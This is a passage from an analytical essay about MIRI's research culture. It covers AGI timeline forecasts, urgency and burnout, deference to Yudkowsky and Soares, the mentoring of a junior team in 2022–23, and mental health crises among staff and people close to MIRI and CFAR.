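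The same plan may have encouraged the feeling Taylor describes. MIRI worked backwards from a good future and concluded that the first AGI project would need strong secrecy, trustworthy leadership and a heavy focus on alignment, among other things. It thought no existing project met all the conditions. An anxious employee could easily conclude that everyone else was failing and that she had to make up for it.

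### The forecast Taylor didn't publish

Taylor was discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when people would develop AGI, on the grounds that a real conversation about this among rationalists would bring AGI sooner. The worry has some logic, because estimating how far away AGI is requires asking what current systems lack, and a good list of missing abilities is also a list of things to build. But by MIRI's own account, AGI was already the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory, whose researchers had little need for a blog post to decide what to work on.

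Silence was harmful because MIRI was changing its research, hiring and publication plans partly in the belief that AGI was closer, and a mistake about timelines would have affected all of them. MIRI had published its own reasons in April, and in October Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that there would be no unmistakable warning before AGI. Readers could therefore see the leaders' case for worrying now, but not the objections of a sceptical researcher who had worked beside them. This made the public discussion one-sided, even if nobody intended it.

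After leaving MIRI, Taylor helped the Median Group, a small research organisation, build a public forecasting model. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* explains that the model assumes AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights, which it tries to separate from increases in computing power. MIRI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. Once both assumptions were public, anyone could compare them with the next few years of AI research. Debating these assumptions in 2017 would have been useful to MIRI, whichever side had won.

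### How a deadline changes the choice of project

Which of two projects looks better can depend on how soon researchers expect AGI. Suppose plan A takes 15 years and then has a 30% chance of success, while plan B takes five years and has a 10% chance. Suppose also that a project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it is finished. If there is a 95% chance that AGI is at least five years away, plan B's overall chance of success is 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10).

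Whether plan A is better than plan B depends on the chance of having 15 years. If that chance is 50%, plan A succeeds 15% of the time (0.50 × 0.30) and is clearly better. If it is 20%, plan A succeeds 6% of the time, and plan B is better. The two plans are equal when the chance is about 32%.

Under MIRI's public estimate, plan A would have been the better choice. If "medium-to-high" meant at least 50%, MIRI thought it had at least a 50% chance of having 18 years, and therefore at least a 50% chance of having 15. A moderate change in timelines wasn't enough to justify abandoning slow research, and MIRI continued its agent foundations work.

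The calculation also depends heavily on the chances of success, which are harder to estimate than the timelines. If plan B works only 5% of the time, its overall chance falls to 4.75%, and plan A is better even in the pessimistic case. A group that debates timelines at length but only guesses at its projects' chances of success may be focusing on the wrong estimate. The example also assumes that everyone must choose the same plan. A field with several teams can pursue both, and each team's choice should depend on what the others are doing.

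In March 2017, Soares predicted that MIRI would produce fewer new public results overall that year, partly because of what researchers would be spending their time on. Work on logical uncertainty and closely related questions had earned a 5 in both 2015 and 2016, on a five-point scale where 5 meant sizable progress, and he predicted a 2 for 2017. So the halving of MIRI's papers that year was at least partly planned.

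MIRI's choice of a new project is harder to explain by timelines. MIRI wrote that AGI would probably have more in common with existing machine learning if it came soon. That seems like a reason to study existing machine learning, and MIRI had announced an agenda for doing so in 2016. But it classed most of that agenda under two headings for which Soares predicted limited progress. The new programme's main aim was to replace gradient descent altogether.

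MIRI gave the reason in its December fundraising post. It expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, so it wanted developers to choose an easier kind from the start. Someone who believes this will see little hope in aligning ordinary machine learning, however soon they expect AGI. Urgency probably affected when MIRI acted and how quickly it grew, but MIRI seems to have chosen what to work on because of a technical judgement about deep learning. Shorter timelines should have made that choice look worse, because it takes time to invent a new foundation for AI and then get companies that already have a working method to adopt it.

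MIRI grew much faster than it had intended. It had once planned to build up slowly to 13–17 researchers and stay there. By December 2017 it wanted about ten more research staff within two years, mostly engineers, and expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019. It spent $6.05 million that year.

In 2020, MIRI used the deadline to justify stopping. Soares wrote that if work was going slowly enough, the field was "better off giving up and pivoting" to projects with a real chance. For example, suppose that after three years plan B still looks five years from completion, and slow progress has cut its chance of success from 10% to 3%. A new five-year plan with a 4% chance is now the better choice, despite the three years already spent on plan B and its better odds at the start.

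But MIRI didn't have a new plan. It was still very pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and said its leaders were searching for something that might work. That was reasonable if they thought the old programme had almost no chance, but the search produced no comparable technical programme before MIRI turned to policy.

### What urgency does to thinking

Urgency can help research by making people ask what matters most and stop doing the rest. In 2017 Soares handed most of his administrative duties to Malo Bourgon so that he could do more research himself. A better example is the decision by MIRI's leaders in 2020 to stop focusing on a failing research programme after about three years. Researchers get attached to their ideas, and an organisation with plenty of money and no need to publish could have kept such a programme going for a decade. The leaders' fear of running out of time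 probably made the failure easier to admit.

Salamon had spent years trying to make people feel the danger of AI, but later warned against the usual response to it. Salamon (2022) observes in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* that people can borrow from their future selves by skipping sleep, exercise or time with friends. This works if the emergency lasts five hours, but over a year, someone who sleeps normally will usually get more done.

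Her second principle is that the right response to an emergency depends on whether you know how to solve it. A homeowner who will lose the house unless he pays the mortgage knows exactly what to do, so it may make sense for him to work long hours at a job that leaves him too tired to think. Someone who doesn't know the solution can't tell which skill or idea will help, so he should protect his general abilities, including his curiosity, even if time is short. Salamon thought AI risk was this second kind of emergency. She wouldn't have been surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, but her advice depended more on how little anyone knew about creating safety than on when the danger would come.

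Salamon's reasoning applies especially well to agent foundations, where the right questions were still unclear. It implies that even a MIRI researcher who was sure that AGI was ten years away should have kept reading widely and taking weekends off.

Salamon allowed that an emergency can also be a wake-up call. Some people who come close to death drop stale obligations and start doing what they care about, and a researcher might leave a predictable project for one that could teach her something. Salamon suggested looking at how the person lives afterwards. Someone who has woken up tends to exercise, study and try new things, while someone who is burning out relies on stimulants and says there is no time for textbooks. A number of people had told her that effective altruism or AI safety had cost them their ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. She called parts of the essay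 hard-to-justify opinion, and it contains no figures on how common this experience was.

A LessWrong reader who later reviewed the essay described another danger. He realised that he was drawn to emergencies because they leave no choice about what to do. In a fire there are no awkward trade-offs to think through. This relief is bad for a theorist, whose job is largely to think through such trade-offs.

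Research on ordinary workplaces gives some support to the case against urgency. In *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer analysed more than 9,000 daily diary entries by 177 people in 22 project teams at seven American companies. On the days of greatest time pressure, people were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days, and the effect lasted for another day or two. They nonetheless tended to feel more creative under pressure, so a group that judges its progress by how its researchers feel may overestimate it.

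People did sometimes think creatively under pressure, usually when they could concentrate on one problem and felt they were on a mission. MIRI's researchers had an unusually strong sense of mission and few distractions, so pressure may have harmed their creativity less. But in an interview reposted in Technoccult's *deadline pressures are bad for creativity* (2012), Amabile doubted that most people could work like this for long without burning out. She also thought most of the organisations she had studied were unlikely to have too little time pressure.

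Other results are mixed. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, surveyed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors in three rounds. Time pressure was linked to lower creativity through burnout, but to higher creativity through job crafting, in which employees reshape their own tasks. This roughly matches Salamon's distinction between burning out and waking up.

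None of these studies fits MIRI closely. Companies' deadlines are days or months away and missing them costs money, whereas MIRI's was perhaps 15 years away and missing it might mean human extinction. The belief that small actions could have enormous consequences wore Taylor down. For over a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about forecasting might help destroy the world. She asks whether it is any surprise that she came to believe her own subtle "mental movements" could too.

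Besides contributing to her later breakdown, that kind of scrupulosity is particularly bad for theoretical work. A theorist has to try out ideas that are probably wrong and discuss them before knowing where they lead. If each idea seems to put the world at risk, having fewer ideas feels safer. A tight schedule would have been easier to deal with, because a manager can move a deadline.

### Whether the timelines were right

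The forecast Taylor heard about in early 2017 covered 2022 to 2032. AGI didn't arrive at the early end of that range, but as of December 2026 about five years of it remain. AI has advanced enough that the forecast looks much better now than it did to many sceptics at the time.

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI progress exceeding forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of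 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but anyone who stretched their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

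Todd was partly scoring his own forecasts, and other sets of forecasts look better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests, although they underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points. So people could predict a year's progress quite well, at least if they expected it to be fast.

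These scores are for forecasts made in 2025, so they don't directly test what people believed in 2017. Longer-range forecasts offer a better comparison. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, based on the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050. The 2017 talk of 5 to 15 years now looks more accurate than Cotra's median. But forecasts of early arrival have also failed. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and he later moved his date to 2040.

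Whether the forecast has come true depends on what "human-level" means. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in the essay shared as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* that the phrase should make people ask "human-level at what?" AI has arguably passed human level in mathematical research, more than five years before the end of the forecast's range. If AGI means a system that can replace most workers, the lack of large effects on employment suggests that it hasn't arrived, and the forecast could still fail.

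Taylor's 2019 doubts about short AI timelines look weaker in hindsight. She argued that funding incentives and fear of rivals were pushing timelines shorter, and that people were being duped. For the technical case against short timelines, she relied on Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning. In 2025 Marcus dismissed a prediction of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", but as Todd points out, the progress came. Taylor never said she was certain that AGI wouldn't arrive within 20 years, and the incentives she described were real. But people can have a financial reason to say something true, so judging their timelines also requires looking at the technology.

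MIRI's leaders deserve credit for how they interpreted AlphaGo, because with more computing power, existing methods did go much further than most experts expected. The success of these methods was also the strongest evidence against MIRI's own programme, because the better deep learning worked, the less likely companies were to give it up for a slower method that they could understand. MIRI was broadly right about timelines, but it spent three years on a project that its leaders then gave up.

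A correct forecast can therefore do little for research, or even harm it. If Taylor had published her sceptical post in 2017, she would probably have been wrong about the timelines, but the replies might have made MIRI explain why its main project was to replace deep learning if deep learning was advancing so quickly. The fear she describes didn't improve anyone's theorems either, even though the danger was real. People who do dangerous work, such as bomb disposal, generally train themselves to stay calm.

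Urgency was one reason MIRI stopped its research programme. It is harder to establish whether urgency also made the research worse, since the leaders might have chosen the same programme if they had expected to have thirty years. A theorist who began a 15-year project in 2017 would now have five years left and AI that can prove difficult theorems, a benefit nobody accounted for at the time. If AI can do more of the proving, the slow work of deciding what to prove may turn out to have been more worthwhile than it seemed under short timelines.

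## Deference to leaders and criticism of the research

Taylor never published her sceptical forecast, so MIRI's leaders never had to answer it in public. They could still have heard the same objections from their staff. They needed that criticism because colleagues, rather than experiments, catch most mistakes in agent foundations. This only works if colleagues who notice flaws think it worthwhile to point them out.

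### What silence costs

Suppose five colleagues read a flawed argument, and each has a 30% chance of spotting the flaw in any month. If whoever spots it always speaks up, the author has an 83% chance of hearing about it in the first month (1 − 0.7⁵) and waits about 1.2 months on average. If each colleague speaks up only one time in five, the monthly chance drops to 27% (1 − 0.94⁵) and the average wait rises to almost four months, even though nobody has forbidden criticism. Meanwhile, the author keeps building on the argument, so a later correction means redoing more work.

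The delay is worse still if the five colleagues assume that their leader has already thought of any objection they could make, because they then stop looking for flaws at all.

Deferring to a leader is often sensible. If a new researcher is right in one out of five disagreements with the leader, she should usually go with the leader's view. But she should still raise every objection, because the four mistaken ones might waste an hour each, while the good one might save a month of work. So it does little harm for junior researchers to trust the leader's judgement as long as they keep arguing and lose no more than an hour each time they do.

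Studies of other workplaces suggest that people hold back around powerful figures. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019), found that after an eminent life scientist died early, collaborators published less in that scientist's area and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital units with better-regarded leaders reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting them. Her result is also a reason for caution about the evidence on MIRI, since a group that discusses its failures openly can look worse than one that keeps quiet.

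### Confidence in Yudkowsky

In 2017 Taylor was talking a lot with Michael Vassar, who discussed the strengths and weaknesses of people's thinking, including that of MIRI's and CFAR's leaders. She writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that Salamon objected, saying Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". By Taylor's account, Salamon feared that people who didn't agree on a single leader would suffer from akrasia, the community's word for failing to do what one has decided to do.

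At the time, Taylor had the impression that Salamon mainly wanted people to coordinate around the same leaders. Years later, Salamon gave a different explanation, which Taylor added to her post. Salamon said she had worried about bias because Vassar was selectively lowering people's opinions and not raising them.

These two worries call for opposite responses. A critic who mentions only failures gives a misleading picture, which can be corrected by adding what he leaves out, such as a list of things Yudkowsky got right. The worry about losing a common leader calls for less criticism. That can make sense in a company that already knows what it is building, and Taylor notes that many startup founders think this way. But MIRI was still trying to find out which ideas were correct, and a research group that agrees on a mistaken idea will put its effort into the wrong work.

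The evidence is thin, consisting of one remembered remark about a third person by Salamon, who ran CFAR, not MIRI. One commenter on *Occupational Infohazards* complained that Taylor had twice misdescribed his words. He thought any summary of hers was more likely than not to misstate what the speaker meant, partly because she tended to pick the remarks that had surprised her most. This seems too harsh as a general rule, but he is right about which remarks she picked. Still, Salamon later explained what she had meant, which suggests that she did say something of the kind.

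In a second remark, someone Taylor doesn't name told her that if she doubted AGI would come soon, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. The argument is poor because a weaker reasoner who knows a relevant fact can be right when a stronger one who doesn't know it is wrong, and Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford. It also changes the subject from AI to her opinion of herself, so she can hardly reply without sounding arrogant.

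People later argued publicly on the EA Forum about how far to trust Yudkowsky. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* acknowledges that he developed many of the first arguments about AI risk and has thought about it for a very long time. But it argues that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology, without obviously learning from the earlier ones. The post concludes that this record at least offsets the reasons to defer to him, so his risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

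The post is about forecasts, which nobody can check line by line. A proof requires no deference, because any competent reader can verify it. Deconfusion falls between the two, because a reader can examine the argument that a concept is confused, but whether a new concept will lead to progress is partly a forecast. The 2017 programme rested on several such forecasts.

Deference can also hide how much experts disagree. One alignment researcher complained that the AI Alignment Forum misrepresented the debate over whether people can align AI built with existing methods. The researcher said that hardly anyone except Yudkowsky and a core group at MIRI thought this was impossible, and that even some people who had worked at MIRI, such as Evan Hubinger, disagreed with them. The 2017 programme was based on the view that it was impossible.

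An EA Forum commenter described a milder case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Soares argued that this method is biased, since disaster could happen in many ways. The commenter felt social pressure to treat the matter as settled and ignore Carlsmith's estimate, rather than give both views some weight. Someone replied that the commenter's friends might be mistaking an argument they found persuasive for one that had refuted the alternative.

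### Soares's remark about AGI

*Occupational Infohazards* describes a conversation between Taylor and her boss, Soares. She understood him to say that the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't explain how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself and said she was capable of it. Taylor thought this was ridiculous. She compared it to a machine learning course in which the final project is a working AGI and students may not ask for hints. She came to believe that MIRI wanted her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner circle.

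Soares thought she might have conflated two things. He remembered her arguing that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. He had replied that anyone confident of this must know something definite about what is missing. When she didn't seem to see his point, he said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in published papers and only needed assembling. He meant only that she couldn't rule this out, and didn't think it especially likely.

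Soares guessed that the encouragement to work it out came from an exercise he had been recommending for years. Every six months or so, a researcher would open a text file and try to write a rough program for a safe AGI, ignoring all limits on computing power. The researcher was unlikely to succeed, but would learn from getting stuck what they didn't yet understand. Soares believed he had seen Taylor recommend something similar to job candidates, so he may have mentioned it in shorthand, assuming she would understand. He told her in 2021 that he had never thought she could design a workable AGI and had never meant to suggest that he had a design himself.

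Taylor added Soares's corrections to her post but defended her original reading. She argued that AI researchers often produce designs that don't work, so another one would be no evidence about whether the pieces of AGI already existed. If Soares offered the exercise as support for his claim, he must have expected it to produce a design that worked. Her inference is reasonable if the remark and the exercise belonged to the same argument, but Soares says they didn't.

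Soares was right that confidence in long timelines requires evidence, although confidence in short ones does too. The exchange mostly shows how long a simple misunderstanding could last. If Taylor had asked Soares in 2017 whether he was claiming to have a design, a one-word answer would have settled it, but it took until December 2021. She later explained that she could have asked more clarifying questions, but that this "felt expensive" under the stress she describes. MIRI's secrecy made the misunderstanding worse, because an employee who knows that colleagues have secret projects can't easily tell an exasperated remark from a hint.

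Another of Taylor's objections took about as long to succeed. In 2017 she told Soares, who was responsible for a MIRI blog post about the newly founded OpenAI, that the post was misleading because it sounded more positive than MIRI's leaders felt. He answered that it wasn't a lie, since "excited" can describe a strong feeling without implying a good one. By the end of 2021 he had changed his mind. He explained that he had thought it politic to praise OpenAI's good points in public and try to improve it in private. He now considered the post a mistake, credited Taylor with seeing this early, and decided against writing in a diplomatic voice on MIRI's behalf. He deserves credit for conceding the point in public, but he had first dismissed a correct objection on a technicality, and the delay was longer than the whole 2017 programme.

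Taylor and Soares also disagreed about whether MIRI's leaders had discouraged her from talking to critics. Soares remembered saying he had little intellectual respect for some of the people she talked to, usually adding that this needn't stop her. He accepted that such a comment may have sounded like discouragement coming from an employer, but was confident he had never told anyone who they could talk to. He also said that if Taylor had stayed and her research hadn't recovered, he would eventually have fired her for poor performance. He doubted that her conversations with Vassar would help her research recover.

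Soares said he did not require researchers to share his views. Plenty of people at MIRI disagreed with him, and he looked for researchers who had a coherent vision they believed in. This is a good standard for a theoretical group, but it is hard to apply fairly. A new way of thinking can look confused from the outside, and Soares had to distinguish it from actual confusion in people whose assumptions he rejected. A researcher who knew that he judged both her arguments and her job performance had some reason to avoid the more ambitious disagreements with him.

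### The team Soares mentored

All of these accounts of 2017 depend on memories several years old. There is a much fresher record of a team that Soares mentored from September 2022 to September 2023. In September 2023, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, began a written conversation about it on LessWrong, and three of Kwa's teammates joined in. (Bird Concept and Raemon are user names.)

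Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started the team. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. They were inexperienced. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and Kwa thought nobody else had done more than a year and a half of research.

Their first task was to describe the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the danger that an AI's abilities will spread to new areas faster than its alignment does. For example, a system that training had made honest in ordinary conversation might learn to do original science, and could then form plans that the training had never covered. Barnett recalled that the team began by asking how existing alignment proposals would fail in such cases, and hoped to write something comparable to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Over time the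 team shifted to studying goal-directed thinking in an idealised form.

Barnett later got the impression that Soares believed this had been the goal from the beginning. Barnett didn't remember it that way, and thought the team would have chosen better problems early on if it had known. He guessed that Soares had wanted to see whether the team would find good directions by itself, or that Soares thought telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett accepted that a test of research taste was partly fair, but said Soares could have told them about it.

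Soares met the team during about one week in six, for roughly four hours a day. If those were five-day weeks, he gave them an average of more than three hours a week, which is more than many doctoral students get from their advisers. The problem was the long gap between visits. He visited only eight or nine times a year, and if the team took a wrong turn the day after he left, five weeks could pass before he saw it. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would demand more of him.

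For most of the year, the team would take up a problem, decide it was too hard or wasn't what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months. Kwa felt they learned very little from the abandoned directions. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked what else Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. One was to build a transparent program that could solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that "it" is the trophy. The other idea was to study how neural networks transfer a style, for instance by redrawing a photograph in the manner of a painter.

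Kwa worked on these ideas intermittently for several months and made little headway. When he asked for advice, Soares explained that he wasn't very excited about either of them and had only meant that the work might not be totally useless if Kwa was excited. As with Taylor, an employee had taken a tentative remark from Soares as a firmer one, and this time the misunderstanding led to months of largely unproductive research.

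### Ideas the team could not see

Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas about intelligence from the team he was mentoring, because he thought the ideas were close to ones that would make AI more powerful. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but believed that good researchers could do good work without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

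This reasoning is somewhat circular, since Soares gave the team's low chance of success as a reason for withholding his ideas, and withholding them presumably lowered that chance. The decision could still have been right. If sharing the ideas would have raised the team's chances from 2% to 4%, even a small risk of a serious leak might have outweighed the gain. Kwa thought the project seemed more likely to succeed with full access to Soares's thinking, but he wasn't sure it would have.

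Team members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the team, but could share their own as they saw fit. However, the project's purpose was for members to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost every idea was partly his. Before sharing an idea, a member would have needed a long conversation about which insights had come from which others. Kwa said this strongly discouraged members from sharing at all.

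The theory behind the rules was that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking is useful for both aligning and building AI, so it might spread from the team to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI. Kwa didn't think they had enough evidence for this. He suggested that a team like his could work openly until it began to produce impressive results, then go private, because breakthroughs rarely arrive all at once.

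His best evidence is a conversation with Buck Shlegeris near the end of the project. Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. In 2019, Shlegeris had defended MIRI's limited contact with critics, so he was hardly a hostile reader. Kwa apparently learned more about the project's prospects from that conversation than from months of working on it. Nobody knows whether Shlegeris would have persuaded the rest of the team, and Gillen and Hebbar evidently still thought the work was worth pursuing.

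### Four verdicts

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by what the team produced. He blamed a combination of the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of talking to Soares. Kwa wrote that Soares would state a surprising view about alignment as if it were obvious and not really explain it. He also found Soares's analogies unhelpful. In one, Soares argued that training an AI to have some property needn't make it learn the property well, just as Kwa could be trained to predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves and still not beat grandmasters.

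When Soares thought someone was confused or had a mistaken approach, he became visibly distressed and sad. Kwa believed this had taught the team to disagree with Soares less. Kwa still had many disagreements and expected Soares could talk him out of some of them, but was "too afraid to bring them all up". He thought Soares would probably despair and stop talking to him if he did. Unlike most evidence about deference at MIRI, this is a researcher's own report of objections he kept to himself. Soares didn't have to threaten anyone for this to happen, because people tend to avoid upsetting someone they admire.

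Gillen's experience was strongly positive. He had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and he found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. In the last few months Soares had looked at the team's research, pointed out where it was going wrong and taught them to recognise the signs, which Gillen considered incredibly valuable. Kwa's wish for concrete problems puzzled him, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of what they were there to learn. But he called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems with Soares had roughly halved its pace.

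Barnett placed himself between the two. He thought the team had often lost several months at a time on work Soares didn't find promising, and could have avoided this. He also found the conversations uncomfortable in the ways Kwa described. But he thought much more clearly about alignment than he had a year before, and had learned things he doubted anyone could get from MIRI's public writing.

Hebbar wrote that he was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started around the end of June, and that it would definitely not have existed without Soares's mentoring. His problem was far from formally defined, but it felt concrete enough to him. He added that one person can have a clear enough sense of such a problem to work on it without being able to convey it to anyone else.

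The dates help reconcile these verdicts. Barnett noticed a marked improvement around June 2023, when the team understood what Soares wanted and began to learn specific research methods, but called it too little, too late. Gillen had arrived only in May, and Hebbar's promising direction began in late June. Kwa had worked full-time from September to March and part-time after that, so he did most of his work before the improvement. If this explanation is right, Soares's mentoring worked fairly well once people knew how to use it, but they needed about nine months to learn how.

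Lucassen and Larsen gave no verdict in the conversation, and four people are too few to show what was typical of MIRI. The team also began well after MIRI had moved on from the 2017 programme, so its troubles can't explain what went wrong in that programme. An inexperienced team working on a very hard problem would probably have produced little after a year under any mentor, and Kwa himself wondered whether there had been anything to find.

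### What Soares and other staff said

Bird Concept and colleagues wrote the conversation without Soares and then showed it to him. He replied that he had only skimmed it, but thought it left out how the arrangement had started. As he recalled, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much attention, so they settled on occasional attention, and he gave it a "sad/grudging shot". He thought this explained many of the shortcomings that otherwise looked like needless mistakes.

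On the lack of concrete problems, Soares remembered Kwa asking how to learn abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares wished this were possible but didn't see how. He was trying to teach Kwa how to follow his own curiosity, so he told him to try a project if Kwa felt he could learn from it. Soares said that if he had known how to solve alignment with experiments on a small model, he would have been doing them himself.

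This is a fair defence against the charge that Soares ran a bad programme, since he never set out to run one. Kwa also knew in advance that Soares would have limited time. The defence does less to explain why Soares withheld his goals and opinions, because a mentor with little time has more reason to say early and plainly which projects he thinks are pointless.

The conversation prompted a former contractor to describe how Soares treated office staff. The contractor had worked in operations at MIRI from September 2017 to June 2018, during the first year or so of the 2017 programme. The contractor said Soares got angry about small things, such as bread running out. After Soares had a flat tyre on the way to work, the contractor tried to explain having had trouble with the bicycle pump, and Soares snapped "Learn!" and left the room. People had told the contractor that Yudkowsky was arrogant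 and difficult, but the contractor found him neutral at worst and sometimes friendly.

Soares replied that these sounded like accurate accounts of real events, and apologised. He added some context, including that someone had told him his tyres would be inflated and that a blowout on the road is dangerous. He thought he had improved a little since then, and he had reduced the number of people reporting to him.

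The contractor did no research, so the story is weak evidence of how Soares took technical criticism, and Kwa describes sadness rather than anger. The contractor's reasons for staying silent for five years are more useful. The contractor wanted to avoid trouble, believed nobody would listen, and was reluctant to interfere with saving the world. The last reason applies to research too. People who believe that one person may be essential to humanity's survival will put up with a lot before complaining about him, and may also treat a technical objection as a distraction.

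People also held back criticism when nobody was unpleasant to them. A theorist whom MIRI had funded later wrote that it had made solid contributions but had been something of an echo chamber and relied too heavily on its founders' ideas. The theorist also wrote that MIRI had neglected established subjects such as learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, partly out of hubris. The theorist had mostly not felt comfortable saying this while being paid by MIRI, though MIRI never applied any pressure. Every employer discourages criticism in this way, but MIRI had few outside readers to supply the criticism that was missing.

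### Learning from someone unusual

The best argument for putting up with a difficult mentor is that research judgement is hard to write down. A theorist has to sense which problems are both important and solvable, and whether a new definition is an insight or a change of words. Students in many subjects learn this judgement by working beside someone who has it. If Soares saw things about alignment that others missed, a junior researcher might reasonably accept some unpleasant conversations to learn how he saw them.

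Kwa, the team's most critical member, agreed with much of this. Asked whether he would have expected the team to do better without Soares, he answered "definitely no". Their whole bet was on learning to understand Soares's views and style. Without him, nothing would have set them apart from other junior researchers, who had little chance of success in a field as hard as agent foundations. Raemon suggested that people's inconvenient traits are often closely connected to their valuable ones, and he was inclined to treat Soares as a resource that couldn't adapt very much.

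That may be true of Soares's temperament, but several of the worst problems had little to do with it. He could have told the team at the start that he wanted it to study goal-directed thinking, or told Kwa that he saw no point in the Winograd project, without becoming more patient or hiding his distress. A weekly meeting would have been a greater sacrifice, and he was entitled to refuse it.

Apprenticeship also depends on frequent correction. When a carpenter's apprentice ruins a joint, the carpenter sees it within the hour, and both can look at the same piece of wood. Soares's team saw him one week in six and could not see most of the ideas he was judging them by. The argument for learning from an unusual thinker therefore counts against the way this team had to do it, and Gillen praised the months when Soares was correcting their work directly.

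The members did correct one another. Gillen wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, because the agent could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, which led them to problems MIRI had studied years before, including some that motivated logical induction. Gillen didn't claim to have found anything new to other people. But Barnett's objection moved the work forward, and he could make it without worrying about how Gillen would take it.

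A researcher who learns to see every problem as their mentor does will eventually be a poor critic of that mentor. Barnett seems to have noticed this risk. By the end, he could put on what he called his "Nate-hat" and predict why Soares would reject a proposal, but he was also stepping back from the project to work out what he himself believed.

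## Mental health crises and the loss of researchers

A researcher who becomes seriously ill may do no research for months, whereas one who steps back from a project, as Barnett did, can keep working on alignment elsewhere. Taylor's posts describe several mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR, and readers argued about their causes more than about anything she wrote on research. How much research the field lost to these crises depends on how many of the people affected were researchers and whether they would otherwise have stayed.

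### The documented cases

Taylor's own crisis began in the autumn of 2017, three to four months after she left MIRI. *Occupational Infohazards* describes a psychedelic trip, three nights without sleep, and about a week in which friends tried to look after her at home. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house. She was severely depressed for months afterwards and still hadn't fully recovered in 2021. While psychotic, she believed she was evil by nature and had destroyed significant parts of the world. For several days she was catatonic, afraid that moving would hurt the people around her.

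*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* reports at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations among people close to the two organisations. At least one of these people had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done shorter-term work with it. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events but worked for neither organisation, went to jail after a paranoid episode. Taylor also mentions two suicides in the wider Berkeley community. She describes both people as long-time LessWrong writers and connects their deaths with scrupulosity and with a small group that had broken away because it thought CFAR was corrupt.

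By December 2021 Taylor had heard of two former MIRI employees, besides herself, who had experienced psychosis since 2017. She had already included one of them in her October count. She gives no names or diagnoses, which protects them but means outsiders can't check the cases. Of the three cases, only hers has a detailed first-hand account.

Even people close to MIRI disagreed about the number of cases. In the 2023 discussion of the Bloomberg article, a commenter defending MIRI wrote that, to their knowledge, no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. Taylor had had one less than six years earlier, but after she left MIRI, so the statement could still be true if it excluded recent former employees.

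### How many cases to expect

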